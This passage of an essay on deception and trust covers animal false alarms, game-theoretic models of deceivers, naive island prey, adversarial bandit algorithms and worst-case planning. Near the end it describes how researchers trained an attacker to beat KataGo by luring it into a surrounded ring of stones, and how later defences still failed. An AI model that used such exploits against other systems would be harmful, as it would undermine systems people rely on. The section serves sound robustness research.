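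The monkeys gave 25 deceptive alarms in 45 hours of observation, or 0.56 per monkey per hour. They gave four alarms in response to possible real threats. Leaving out calls that followed an attack or another monkey's alarm, 86% of the alarms were false. At that rate, a monkey gains by fleeing only if escaping a real predator is worth more than about six times what it loses by leaving the food. That is plausible, since a monkey that ignores a real puma may die.

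Low-ranking monkeys, which can't take food by force, gave 24 of the 25 false alarms. In 10 cases at least one other monkey fled, and in seven of those the caller probably got more to eat. Wheeler notes that in earlier studies of birds, too, false alarms could outnumber true ones and still regularly make listeners flee.

The 86% figure comes from trials that put valuable food in a few small places, where a false alarm is most useful. The calls were more common when the bananas were on fewer platforms. It doesn't measure how many alarms are false on an ordinary day in the forest.

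Listeners also respond differently near contested food. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, compared monkeys' reactions to urgent alarms that had no visible cause.

| Listener's response | Away from contested food (44 alarms) | At the platforms (105 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fled | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| Only looked around | 25.0% | 21.9% |
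| Did nothing | 47.7% | 70.5% |

The monkeys fled much less often at the platforms but scanned their surroundings about as often. The threshold can explain this, because each response has its own *b* and *k*. Suppose fleeing brings 10 units if the predator is real and loses 2 if not, while scanning brings 8 and loses 0.1. Fleeing is then worthwhile on average until 83% of alarms are false, and scanning until 99% are. If 86% are false, a monkey should scan but not flee.

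This caution limits the callers' success but doesn't end it. If six monkeys hear a false alarm and each has a 7.6% chance of fleeing, the chance that at least one flees is 38%, close to the 40% that Wheeler saw. One monkey leaving is often enough to let the caller onto the platform, although in three of the ten cases other monkeys stayed and the caller couldn't get in.

Monkeys don't seem to tell false alarms from true ones by their sound. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, measured 28 acoustic features of true and false alarms and found hardly any difference. They also played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food, which reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 alarms prompted by model predators or other apparent threats. Monkeys therefore seem to judge an alarm mainly by where they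 hear it.

It is less certain that they do this because of the lies. A monkey competing for bananas might ignore all kinds of calls. Wheeler had also expected monkeys on or beside a platform to flee least, because they had the most food to lose. But those just beside one fled most often, in 4 of 17 cases. They may have been closest to the caller, and so in the most danger if the predator was real.

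Other animals judge alarms by who gives them. Siberian jays live in groups and call to warn of perched predators, but neighbours sometimes intrude and give the same calls to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021, *Who do you trust?*) played recorded warnings to breeding birds. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. When a listener can tell callers apart, *d* is the share of each caller's alarms that are lies, so the listener can ignore a frequent liar without ignoring everyone else.

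Not every victim becomes more sceptical. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) also found false alarms in a Chinese monkey. The monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high, and the researchers found no direct evidence that they defend against the deception.

### A thief that changes its call

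The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, follows meerkats and birds such as the pied babbler as they dig for food. It often warns them of real predators. But when one of the animals it follows finds good food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food while the finder runs for cover.

Scientific American reports that researchers followed 64 drongos for nearly 850 hours and saw almost 700 attempts at theft. Stolen food made up nearly a quarter of what the birds ate. That figure includes thefts that didn't involve lying, though it is sometimes cited as the share drongos get by lying. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, about half the thefts in an earlier study involved a false alarm. If both kinds of theft bring in equal amounts of food, false alarms provide about an eighth of a drongo's diet.

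*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) covers the same study of 64 birds. It reports that victims respond less to a false alarm when a drongo repeats it, as the threshold would lead us to expect, but keep responding if the call changes. According to Live Science's *Sly Birds Cleverly 'Cry Wolf' to Steal Food*, drongos do alter their calls, which keeps victims from getting used to the trick. Drongos can imitate the alarms of many other species, including their victims. Science News reports that they use such imitations in more than 40% of their attempts to steal food, and that recordings of imitated alarms distracted babblers for longer than the drongo's own alarm did.

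An invented example shows why imitation works. Suppose babblers hear 40 drongo alarms, of which 30 are false, so that *d* is 75%. They also hear 35 alarms from other babblers, all true. If the drongo gives half its false alarms as imitations of babblers, 15 of the 25 drongo calls are false (60%), as are 15 of the 50 real and imitated babbler calls (30%). The drongo gives as many false alarms as before, but both kinds of call are now more reliable than drongo calls were without imitation. If babblers stopped responding to babbler calls, they would also miss the 35 true warnings from other babblers.

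Babblers have a further reason to put up with drongos, which is that they catch more food when one is on guard. While a drongo waits on its perch, it gives a quiet "twank" every four or five seconds. In *Singing for Your Supper*, Radford, Bell and colleagues watched babblers just before and after a drongo began to keep watch. Once it did, the babblers looked up less, spread out more and caught more food. Recordings of the twank had the same effect in eight groups, so the sound alone was enough, though babblers generally responded more strongly to another babbler on guard.

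Radford and colleagues suggest that the calls may have evolved as manipulation, because babblers that find more food give drongos more to steal. They also think that the relationship may be changing from parasitism to mutualism. Such a change would fit the energy argument, but they didn't show that babblers gain more food from a drongo's presence than they lose to its thefts.

### Diving in football

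Frequency dependence works only if the animal that responds to a lie also suffers from it. In football, the person deceived may not be the one who suffers. A player who dives pretends that an opponent has knocked him over, hoping that the referee will award a free kick. If the referee is fooled, the other team suffers.

David, Condon and colleagues (2011), in *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, studied ten televised matches from each of six professional leagues. Using slow-motion replays, an observer counted 169 dives and 2,633 falls caused by tackles, so 6% of these falls were dives. Referees awarded a free kick for about a third of the dives, compared with 45% of the tackles, and didn't punish any of the dives.

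Players dived more where they had more to gain. Dives were twice as frequent in the area nearest the opponents' goal as in any defensive area, even though referees rewarded a smaller share of them there. Players also dived more when the score was level, although this may be partly because scores are level for more of a match.

David and colleagues found that referees rewarded a larger share of dives in leagues where players dived more, the opposite of what they had expected. The six leagues ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. The simplest explanation is that players dive more where referees are easier to fool, but players in some leagues may just be better at diving.

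There is some evidence that receivers limit deception, as the study's title claims. In four leagues, referees rewarded a significantly smaller share of dives than of tackles. They also told the two apart better when they were probably closer to the fall. But referees punished no dives, and dives succeeded where they were common, which suggests that the limit is weak.

### Cooperation creates an opening

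In repeated games, cooperation survives if players help only those who help them. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) shows that this rule also rewards anyone who can hide a refusal to help.

Their model has three strategies. Conditional cooperators give up *c* to give a partner *b*, but try to help only other cooperators. Open defectors never help, and cooperators help them by mistake with probability *s*. Deceivers never help either, but give up *h* to hide this, which succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, cooperators may still help by mistake, so a deceiver receives help from a cooperator with probability *q* + *s* − *qs*.

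Let *b* = 10, *c* = 2, *s* = 0.2 and *h* = 1. If nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, the average payoffs are:

| | Deception succeeds 90% of the time | Deception succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 8 | 8 |
| **Deceiver** | 8.2 | 5 |
| **Open defector** | 2 | 2 |

Open defectors can't invade in either case. Deceivers can invade if their trick works more than 87.5% of the time. But once they have replaced the cooperators, nobody is left to deceive, and the disguise still lowers each deceiver's payoff by 1. Open defectors have no disguise to maintain, so they replace the deceivers, leaving neither deception nor the cooperation it depended on.

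Deceivers and cooperators can coexist in this model only if deception becomes less effective as it spreads, perhaps because cooperators learn to spot it. McNally and Jackson assume that a deceiver's chance of success is one minus the deceivers' share of the population, so a deceiver nearly always succeeds when deceivers are very rare and succeeds half the time when they are half the population. The next table gives the model's solutions for several costs of helping, with the other values unchanged.

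| Cost of helping | Stable share of deceivers | Average payoff | Payoff if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 6.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 32% | 4.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 57% | 1.3 | 6 |
| 5 | None, because cooperation collapses | 0 | 5 |

The more an animal gives up to help, the more it saves by only pretending to. Deceivers do less well as they become more common, and this frequency dependence stops them from taking over completely. But when helping has a cost of 4, they are still the majority.

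In this model, deception benefits the deceiver only because there are cooperators to exploit. Among open defectors, a deceiver would spend resources on its disguise and gain nothing. So if selection favours cooperation, it may favour deception too, whereas Premise 4 treats cooperation as the alternative to exploitation.

McNally and Jackson looked for this pattern in 24 primate species. They gave each species a score from zero to three for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for the young of others, and compared it with the number of recorded deceptions. They took most of the records from Byrne and Whiten's survey and added later cases. They also allowed for how much scientists had studied each species, how closely the species were related, and neocortex size.

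McNally and Jackson found significantly more recorded deception in species with more kinds of cooperation. Neocortex size had no significant effect after they accounted for cooperation, although Byrne and Corp had found one. Cooperation may therefore matter more to deception than brain size does. But McNally and Jackson call their results initial support rather than a proper test, because the records are mostly anecdotes and their cooperation score ignores how often each species cooperates.

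In their model, any animal can meet any other. *Costly hide and seek pays* puts the same three strategies on a grid where players meet only their neighbours. The strategies can then spread in waves, with cooperators replacing open defectors, open defectors replacing deceivers, and deceivers replacing cooperators. The paper reports that, up to a point, deceivers become more common when their disguise costs more. This is probably because they spread more slowly among the cooperators, who then replace more of the open defectors, the deceivers' main rivals. The result counts against premise 2, which assumes that costlier deception must do worse.

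Getting better at recognizing open defectors doesn't necessarily help the cooperators on the grid either, because deceivers may take the defectors' place. But if the disguise burdens deceivers enough and cooperators recognize open defectors often enough, only cooperators survive.

### When refusing is worse than being fooled

A victim may go on being deceived even when it could learn to refuse deceivers, because it would then refuse some honest partners too. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled this for males that respond to false mating signals, such as those of *Photuris* fireflies and some orchids. Bolas spiders also send such signals, imitating the scent of female moths to attract males, which they then eat.

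In the model, females' signals vary around an average, and so do the mimics'. A male accepts any signal close enough to the female average. If he narrows the range he accepts, he refuses more mimics but also more females. How bad this trade-off is depends on how accurate the mimics are.

The table applies Lehtonen and Whitehead's formula to a case in which half the signals come from mimics. A male spends 1 unit of time and energy on a real mating, 0.9 on a mimic and 0.1 on refusing either. Distances are in standard deviations, a measure of how much females' signals vary.

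| Mimics' distance from the female average | Range the male accepts | Mimics refused | Females refused | Matings per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Everything | 0% | 0% | 0.53 |
| 3 | Within 2 | 84% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 1 | Within 1 | 52% | 32% | 0.57 |
| 0 (perfect copy) | Within 1 | 32% | 32% | 0.50 |

A choosy male does much better than one that accepts everything if the mimic is poor. He gains little if the mimic is better, and he does worse if it is perfect, because he refuses females as often as mimics. Selection then removes choosiness. Lehtonen and Whitehead say that receivers "give up", and they found this across a wide range of conditions.

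Changing the share of mimics affected how choosy males became along the way, but not the final outcome, so mimics in this model don't persist by being rare. The burden of mimicry on the mimic matters more. When that burden is small, mimics win even if being fooled greatly harms the male. Copying a scent can be an especially small burden, and one orchid, *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*, attracts its wasp with a single compound. When mimicry is a heavy burden and being fooled greatly harms the male, males win and mimicry disappears.

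Males stay moderately choosy only if mimicry burdens the mimics and they have few alternatives to it. The burden then keeps them from perfecting their mimicry, and the lack of alternatives keeps them from giving it up.

The model probably makes victims look more helpless than they are, because it assumes that females can't change their signals. If they could, a population might evolve a new scent and escape the deception for a while. The model also assumes that a male loses no more by being fooled than by really mating. That seems reasonable for a wasp at an orchid, but a moth eaten by a spider may lose many future matings, so male moths have more reason to be choosy than the model allows.

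### Lies with no honest signals to copy

The same kind of reasoning predicts that deception should fail among plants. Experiments have shown that when caterpillars attack a tomato plant, neighbours connected to it by root fungi increase their own defences. A popular explanation is that the injured plant warns the others. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) models whether such warnings could evolve.

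Researchers found that honest warnings between plants are not usually stable. Neighbours compete for light and nutrients, so a plant that warns them helps its rivals. Even when the neighbours are relatives, this competition cancels the benefit of helping them. Honest warnings can evolve if a plant can direct them to its relatives, though biologists disagree about whether plants can do this.

In the model, false warnings between plants can spread at first because they make neighbours waste resources on defence, which leaves those neighbours weaker competitors. But selection then favours neighbours that ignore the warnings, so the dishonesty is temporary. Nobody has yet looked for false warnings between real plants.

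Scott and colleagues contrast this with the drongo, whose false alarms can last because they don't remove the benefit of responding. They describe such lies as stable at a low frequency, but the threshold allows a high frequency when an attack does much more harm than preparing for it. Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage and preparing for it takes 1 unit. A warned plant then gains 9 if the warning is true and loses 1 if it is false, so it should respond until 90% of warnings are false. But if no plant gains by giving true warnings, all warnings are false, which exceeds even this limit. Drongos and babblers have their own reasons to give true alarms, so there are always some for a liar to imitate.

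The fungus could also give the warning. It trades minerals for sugar with the plants it connects, so it benefits when they stay healthy. In the model, selection can favour a fungus that detects an attack on one plant and alerts the others, but never one that raises false alarms. False alarms would make the plants divert resources to defence, leaving them less able to supply the fungus with sugar.

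## What happens when an agent shaped by a safe environment meets an adversary?

Capuchin monkeys and babblers live among animals that deceive them, and they ignore some of the false signals. According to Premise 5, a learning agent may start with more trust and assume the world is mostly benign. Remote islands offer a natural test of that advice, because many island animals evolved with few predators and people have since introduced new ones.

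### The birds of Guam

Guam, an island of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific, had no tree-climbing snakes until the brown tree snake arrived after the Second World War, probably hidden in salvaged military equipment. In the 1960s wildlife officials noticed that birds had vanished from the southern third of the island. By 1985 most bird species had disappeared or survived only in small pockets near the northern tip. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) recounts that biologists first suspected pesticides or disease, and that few believed a snake could do so much damage.

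*Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), which draws on surveys from 1976 to 1998, found that snakes severely affected 22 of the island's 25 resident bird species, including 17 of the 18 native ones. Twelve species probably stopped breeding on the main island, and eight others declined by at least 90%, some only in the north. Declines of at least 90% took an average of 8.9 years along roadside survey routes and 1.6 years in one 100-hectare forest.

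Julie Savidge, the biologist who identified the snake as the cause, kept bridled white-eyes in an aviary. These small birds sleep side by side. One night a snake got in and ate three of the six birds on a branch. The other three stayed next to its snout until Savidge stepped in. According to Rodda and colleagues, birds elsewhere wake or fly off when a snake eats their neighbour, but Guam's white-eyes seem never to have evolved this response.

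The same birds had coped well with a harsh environment. Typhoons strip Guam's forests every few years, and naval guns levelled some of them during the Second World War, yet as far as anyone knows the fighting wiped out no native bird species. The brown tree snake was a different kind of threat because it searches the branches for sleeping birds.

The collapse had other causes besides naivety. The snakes reached a density of about 100 per hectare, while the birds had probably never exceeded 26. Guam also had far more lizards and rats than comparable mainland forests, so the snakes could keep hunting the last birds when a predator that ate only birds would have starved. Five of the seven introduced bird species suffered badly too, although their ancestors had evolved elsewhere. The species that lasted longest were mainly those that could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon.

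The remedies have mostly kept birds and snakes apart. *Invasive brown treesnakes (Boiga irregularis) move short distances* describes a fence around 55 hectares of forest, with a bulge on the outside that lets snakes leave but not enter. The Guam kingfisher, or sihek, has been extinct in the wild since 1988, but conservationists had rescued 29 birds and bred more. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Extinct in the Wild Sihek Released on Palmyra Atoll* (2024) reports that conservationists chose Palmyra for the first release partly because it has no invasive predators. The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope at Palmyra Atoll* reports that all nine released birds were thriving and that pairs had begun to lay eggs. Their success on Palmyra doesn't show that they could survive on Guam.

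### How quickly quolls lost their fear

Guam's birds may never have had defences against snakes, but northern quolls, kitten-sized marsupial predators from Australia, did have defences against dingoes and cats. One population lost them after the Northern Territory government moved 45 quolls to Astell Island in 2003 to protect them from cane toads, an invasive species that is poisonous to eat. The island also had no dingoes or cats.

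*The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) compared these island quolls with mainland ones after 13 generations. Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them* reports that the researchers offered quolls boxes of mealworms, some scented with cat or dingo. Mainland quolls avoided the predators' scent, but island quolls did not. Young born in captivity to each group behaved like their parents. None of these young had met a predator, so the difference was probably inherited.

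A defence that has become useless but not harmful should fade slowly. Jolly and Phillips, in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, think caution faded fast in the quolls on Astell because it had become a handicap. Without predators, the quolls outgrew the island's food supply within four years. After that, a quoll that stopped eating to look around lost food to bolder neighbours. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single island population with 45 founders, so chance may have played a part.

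The quolls' return to the mainland went badly. Conservationists trained young quolls from the island to avoid toads, and in 2016 they released 22 trained and seven untrained quolls in Kakadu National Park, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Expansion of the 'Toad Smart' Quolls Project*. Three weeks later, three trained quolls were still alive at the site. Among the deaths with a likely cause, dingoes killed six quolls and toads killed four. Nine more trained quolls were released in 2017, and two survived. Toads killed about five of them and a dingo killed one, so the training didn't reliably protect them from toads either. The project then stopped releasing quolls.

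Some safe populations lose their defences more slowly. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* cites evidence that California ground squirrels can still recognize rattlesnakes more than 70,000 years after last living among them. In the Galápagos, small ground finches stayed fearful for generations after people removed invasive predators. The University of Cambridge notes that fleeing wasted time the finches could have spent finding food and mating.

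One explanation for the difference is the multipredator hypothesis, which holds that animals keep their defences against a missing predator as long as some other predator remains. Kangaroos and wallabies fit this pattern, as do the lizards in *What Need for Speed?*, which sprinted slowest on islands with no predators, fastest on islands with cats or martens, and at intermediate speeds on islands with only other predators. Premise 5 is therefore most dangerous when the environment has been completely safe. A few adversaries may be enough to preserve defences that also work against others.

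### Practising on real cats

Conservationists have tried to teach naive animals to fear predators by pairing a stuffed fox or a cat's smell with something unpleasant, such as a loud noise or a squirt of water. Moseby (2022) says in *How living with predators could help native species survive* that the results are generally poor or short-lived. Live predators seem to work better. In one Saudi study, captive-bred houbara bustards survived better after release if they had met a live, muzzled fox, but not if they had met a model.

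Ross, Letnic and colleagues (2019), in *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure*, went further and let cats hunt greater bilbies, rabbit-sized marsupials that dig burrows. One population lived for two years in a 26-square-kilometre paddock with a few feral cats, at most about one per three square kilometres, while another lived without cats. The researchers then moved bilbies from both populations to a third paddock with more cats and radio-tracked 21 from each for up to 40 days.

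Fourteen of the 42 bilbies died, apparently all killed by cats. Twelve lost their transmitters, and 16 were still alive with transmitters on day 40. Bilbies that had lived with cats were more likely to survive. In a separate test in a small pen, the cat-exposed bilbies moved less in the first ten minutes after leaving a burrow, but the difference was gone five minutes later.

The experiment can't show whether individual bilbies learned to be careful or whether cats had already eaten the careless ones. Either would help the population, but only learning helps a bilby that starts out naive. The method worked less well for burrowing bettongs, another small marsupial. Moseby reports that they became harder to approach within 18 months of living with cats and later had longer hind feet and faster reactions, but their survival did not improve significantly.

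These changes were fast compared with what happens in the wild. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* concludes that 4,000 years of living with dingoes and dogs was long enough for mainland bandicoots to recognize dogs, but about 200 years with cats and dogs was too short for bandicoots in Tasmania. Moseby thinks cats and foxes are usually so numerous that they wipe out their prey before it can adapt. The bilbies had time because the researchers kept cat numbers low.

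### What a guard is worth

Suppose an agent can guard against attack by giving up 1 unit per interaction, and the guard always works. An unguarded agent loses 10,000 units when attacked. If a share *q* of interactions are attacks, an unguarded agent loses an average of 10,000 × *q* units per interaction, so guarding is better when *q* is above 1 in 10,000. As with false signals, the best choice depends on the size of the losses as well as the rate.

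On the invented plain in the first section, predators chased a herbivore 1.5 times a year in about 7,300 encounters, or about 1 in 4,900 (0.02%). Under these assumptions, a herbivore should still guard at every encounter, even though most people would call that rate rare. If guarding stopped only half of attacks, the threshold would rise to 1 in 5,000, and guarding would barely be worthwhile.

An agent also has to learn how often attacks happen. To be 95% confident that they happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 interactions, it needs about 30,000 safe interactions, because random attacks at that rate would still leave a 5% chance of meeting none. A herbivore with 20 encounters a day would need just over four years, but it lives for about two. A population can do better because selection pools the experience of many animals. This is presumably why young mainland quolls avoid the smell of dingoes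 even though they have never met one.

### When attackers can choose

So far the attack rate has been fixed, as it would be for falling rocks. But an attacker that gains from attacking unguarded agents and loses from attacking guarded ones will adjust its rate to how often agents are on guard. Game theorists call this an inspection game, after inspectors who must decide how often to check for cheating. Suppose an attacker gains 90 from an unguarded agent and loses 10 if the agent is on guard. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first.

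| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent guards** | −1, −10 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent doesn't guard** | −10,000, +90 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If agents always guard, attackers stay away and guarding becomes wasteful, but if agents never guard, attackers always attack. In the only equilibrium, both sides vary their choices and neither can gain by changing how often it makes each one. Agents guard in 90% of interactions, which makes the average gain from an attack 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Attackers attack in 1 interaction out of 10,000, the rate at which agents do equally well whether or not they guard.

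Attacks are therefore very rare in this world because agents nearly always guard. Only one attack in ten finds an unguarded agent, so successful attacks happen in just 1 interaction out of 100,000. Counting only those attacks understates the value of guarding. They take an average of 0.1 units per interaction, less than the 1 unit a guard uses, but if agents stopped guarding, every attack would gain the attacker 90 units. Attackers would then attack every time, and the agents' average loss would rise from 1 unit to 10,000. Even if agents only reduced their guarding from 90% to 80%, attackers would gain an average of 10 units per attack.

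The attack rate in this equilibrium depends only on the agent's payoffs. If the attacker lost 20 instead of 10 from a failed attack, agents would guard less often, in about 82% of interactions, and attacks would stay at 1 in 10,000. If the agent lost a tenth as much by guarding, attacks would fall to 1 in 100,000. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out this odd property in 1989. He called it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat an opponent who responds to you as if it were the weather.

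Real attackers are slower and less well informed than those in the game. In standard evolutionary models, the two rates circle the equilibrium instead of settling on it, although their long-run averages match the equilibrium values. Predators also can't attack every time, because their numbers and appetites are limited. On an island with no predators, the game doesn't begin, so quolls can drop their guard for years without penalty until a predator arrives or people move them to a place that has predators.

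### Random rewards and hostile ones

The multi-armed bandit is a simple model of repeated choice in learning theory. In each round, a learner picks one of *K* options and sees only that option's reward, which is between 0 and 1. Its regret after *T* rounds is the total reward it would have earned by always picking the single best option, minus the total it did earn. A learner does well if its regret grows much more slowly than *T*, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

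In the stochastic version, each option pays at random around a fixed average. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published a popular method for it, UCB1, in 2002. In round *t* the learner picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliar options. The method is optimistic, in that it treats an option it knows little about as better than it looks, and tries it. With two options whose averages differ by Δ, its expected regret is at most 8 ln *T*/Δ plus a small constant.

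In the adversarial version, an opponent sets the rewards. UCB1 can then fail because anyone who knows the method and the past rewards can calculate its next choice. With two options, the opponent can give 0 to the option UCB1 is about to pick and 1 to the other. After *T* rounds, the learner has earned nothing. The two options together offered *T* units, so one of them offered at least *T*/2, and the regret is at least *T*/2. A predator exploits the same kind of predictability when it waits on a path that an animal never checks.

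The longer a place has been safe, the more slowly a learner that relies on averages reacts when it becomes dangerous. Suppose the learner always returns to the feeding place with the best average so far. Place A has yielded 1 unit of food on each of 1,000 visits, and place B is known to yield 0.5. A predator then moves into A, and every visit there yields 0. The learner needs 1,000 bad visits before A's average falls to 0.5. If A had yielded food on 10,000 visits, the learner would need 10,000 bad ones.

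Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire dealt with predictability in a method called Exp3. The learner chooses at random, with probabilities that favour options that have done well, so an opponent that knows the probabilities still can't know the next choice. When the learner picks an option, it credits that option with the reward divided by the probability of picking it. For example, an option that pays 0.5 and is picked one time in ten gets a credit of 5 that time and nothing the other nine, which averages 0.5. This lets the learner judge rarely chosen options fairly. In a later standard form, Exp3's expected regret over *T* rounds with *K* options is at most √(2*TK* ln *K*), whatever rewards the opponent has planned in advance.

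The table compares the two guarantees for two options, with Δ = 0.2 for UCB1.

| Rounds | UCB1, random rewards | UCB1, hostile rewards | Exp3, any rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At most 369 | Can reach 5,000 | At most 167 |
| 1 million | At most 553 | Can reach 500,000 | At most 1,665 |
| 100 million | At most 738 | Can reach 50 million | At most 16,651 |

These are guarantees rather than typical results, so Exp3 can look better in the first row even when rewards are random. In the long run, a learner that prepares for an adversary and never meets one has a weaker guarantee, because its bound grows with the square root of *T* instead of the logarithm. But after a million rounds the difference is only about a thousandth of a unit per round, while a learner that wrongly assumes random rewards can lose half a unit per round.

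Later methods removed most of this difference. In 2012 Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins published an algorithm that starts by treating rewards as random, keeps testing whether they look random, and switches to an adversarial method if they don't. Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin later showed that one method, Tsallis-INF, comes within a constant factor of the best possible regret for both random and adversarial rewards, without detecting which kind it faces. An agent can therefore benefit from a benign world without assuming the world is benign, and premise 5 loses much of its practical appeal, at least where a mistake affects only one round.

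Even the adversarial guarantee is limited, because it compares the learner with the best option under the rewards the opponent actually set and doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. An animal may choose as well as possible each day among feeding places that a predator is watching, even though different early habits would have kept the predator away. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proved in 2012 that if regret includes such reactions and the opponent can remember everything, no method can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero.

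### Mistakes that end the learning

A learner in a bandit problem always gets another round after a bad choice, but a white-eye killed by a predator on Guam could not try again. Learning theorists call a mistake that a learner can never undo a trap.

Fatal traps limit how well any learning method can be guaranteed to perform. Suppose an animal must eat one of two unfamiliar berries or starve. In one possible world the red berry is deadly and the blue one is safe, and in another the reverse is true. If the animal eats the red berry with probability *p*, it dies with probability *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second, so its risk of death is at least 50% in one of them. It can't safely learn by experiment, because its only experiment is to eat a berry. To do better in both worlds, it needs some prior knowledge, either inherited or gained by watching another animal eat.

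The most serious defence of premise 5 is that an agent that takes every possible trap seriously can't learn much. If it thinks raising its left arm might be fatal, it never raises the arm and never finds out that doing so is harmless. Some optimism seems necessary, and it has worked well so far. Early experimenters with electricity couldn't prove their experiments were safe, but ran them anyway. New genes have arisen for billions of years without destroying all life. Perhaps the world is arranged so that by the time a learner reaches a new danger, it has usually learned enough to survive it.

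But the record comes only from the survivors. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and a lineage that fell into a trap left no descendants to study. Earlier learning also clearly failed to prepare Guam's birds for what came next. They had inherited ways of surviving typhoons, which were of no use against a snake. The bilbies in the paddock had a better chance because a mistake that killed one bilby didn't wipe out the population.

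A long safe record with electricity is good evidence about the next experiment, because the laws of physics don't change when experimenters become careless. A safe record is weaker evidence about an adversary, who may wait to do harm until the agent has stopped checking.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also fail because it never considered the right possibility. A standard Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner that assumes a sequence of heads and tails comes from a biased coin, when the sequence actually runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, the learner has seen five heads and gives the next head a probability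 of 6/9, or 67%, just before eight tails in a row. It makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run, and each mistake takes longer to correct.

Nobody in this example is trying to fool the learner. An opponent could do more harm, and the learner may be unable to describe the opponent at all, because an agent can't contain a perfect model of something more complex than itself. Two agents therefore can't both have perfect models of each other.

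Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, is meant to handle such cases. Its agents hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They judge each plan by its lowest expected payoff across the set and choose the plan that scores highest. They don't need an exact model of an opponent as long as the set covers what the opponent might do.

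The introduction illustrates this with a bet. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player may bet on answering it correctly, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to his mistakes, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet and accepts. But Omega can foresee his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also considers distributions in which the choice of question depends on the answers. Under the worst of these, she would lose money on average by betting, so she refuses and breaks even.

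Ingrid's caution means missing profitable bets when the questioner is harmless. Suppose Omega asks a share *a* of the questions and a coin toss picks the rest. Betting then earns 5 − 52.5*a* cents on average, which is positive as long as Omega asks fewer than about 9.5% of the questions. If Ingrid's set still includes the possibility that Omega asks them all, Ingrid turns down every bet, including many worth taking. A smaller set would allow more bets, but someone has to choose which possibilities to exclude, and excluding a real adversary brings back Bob's problem.

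Worst-case planning doesn't remove traps either. With the two berries, tossing a coin gives the best worst case, but the animal still has a 50% chance of dying. If the set contains a disaster for every possible action, including doing nothing, comparing worst cases doesn't help the agent choose. The approach is useful only when the agent already knows enough to rule out some disasters.

### The Go program that surrounded itself

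KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, is a well-measured example of an agent with a weakness that ordinary opponents hadn't exposed. It learned mostly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Each copy tried to win, but they all shared the same blind spots, so none was likely to exploit them.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues kept one version of the Go program KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was trained with less than 14% as much computing power. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team,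 learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the improved version and two other defences by training new attackers against each. The attackers won 91% of games against the improved KataGo, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program built on a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but most of the new ones were variations on the ring.

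These results don't fit the simplest version of the argument about safe environments, because self-play had given KataGo millions of games against a capable opponent. But KataGo had never trained against an opponent that adapted to its errors while it stayed fixed. The ring appeared so rarely in play before 2022 that anyone estimating the risk from KataGo's past games would have put it close to zero. An attacker that had found this weakness used it to win nearly every game.

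The versions tested in 2024 are now more than two years old, and current programs may resist all of these attacks. Beating ordinary opponents doesn't show that they do, because KataGo was already winning those games when it had the weakness. A better test is to train a new attacker against the current program and see whether the attacker wins.

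## Do nature's restraints on exploitation apply to AI agents?

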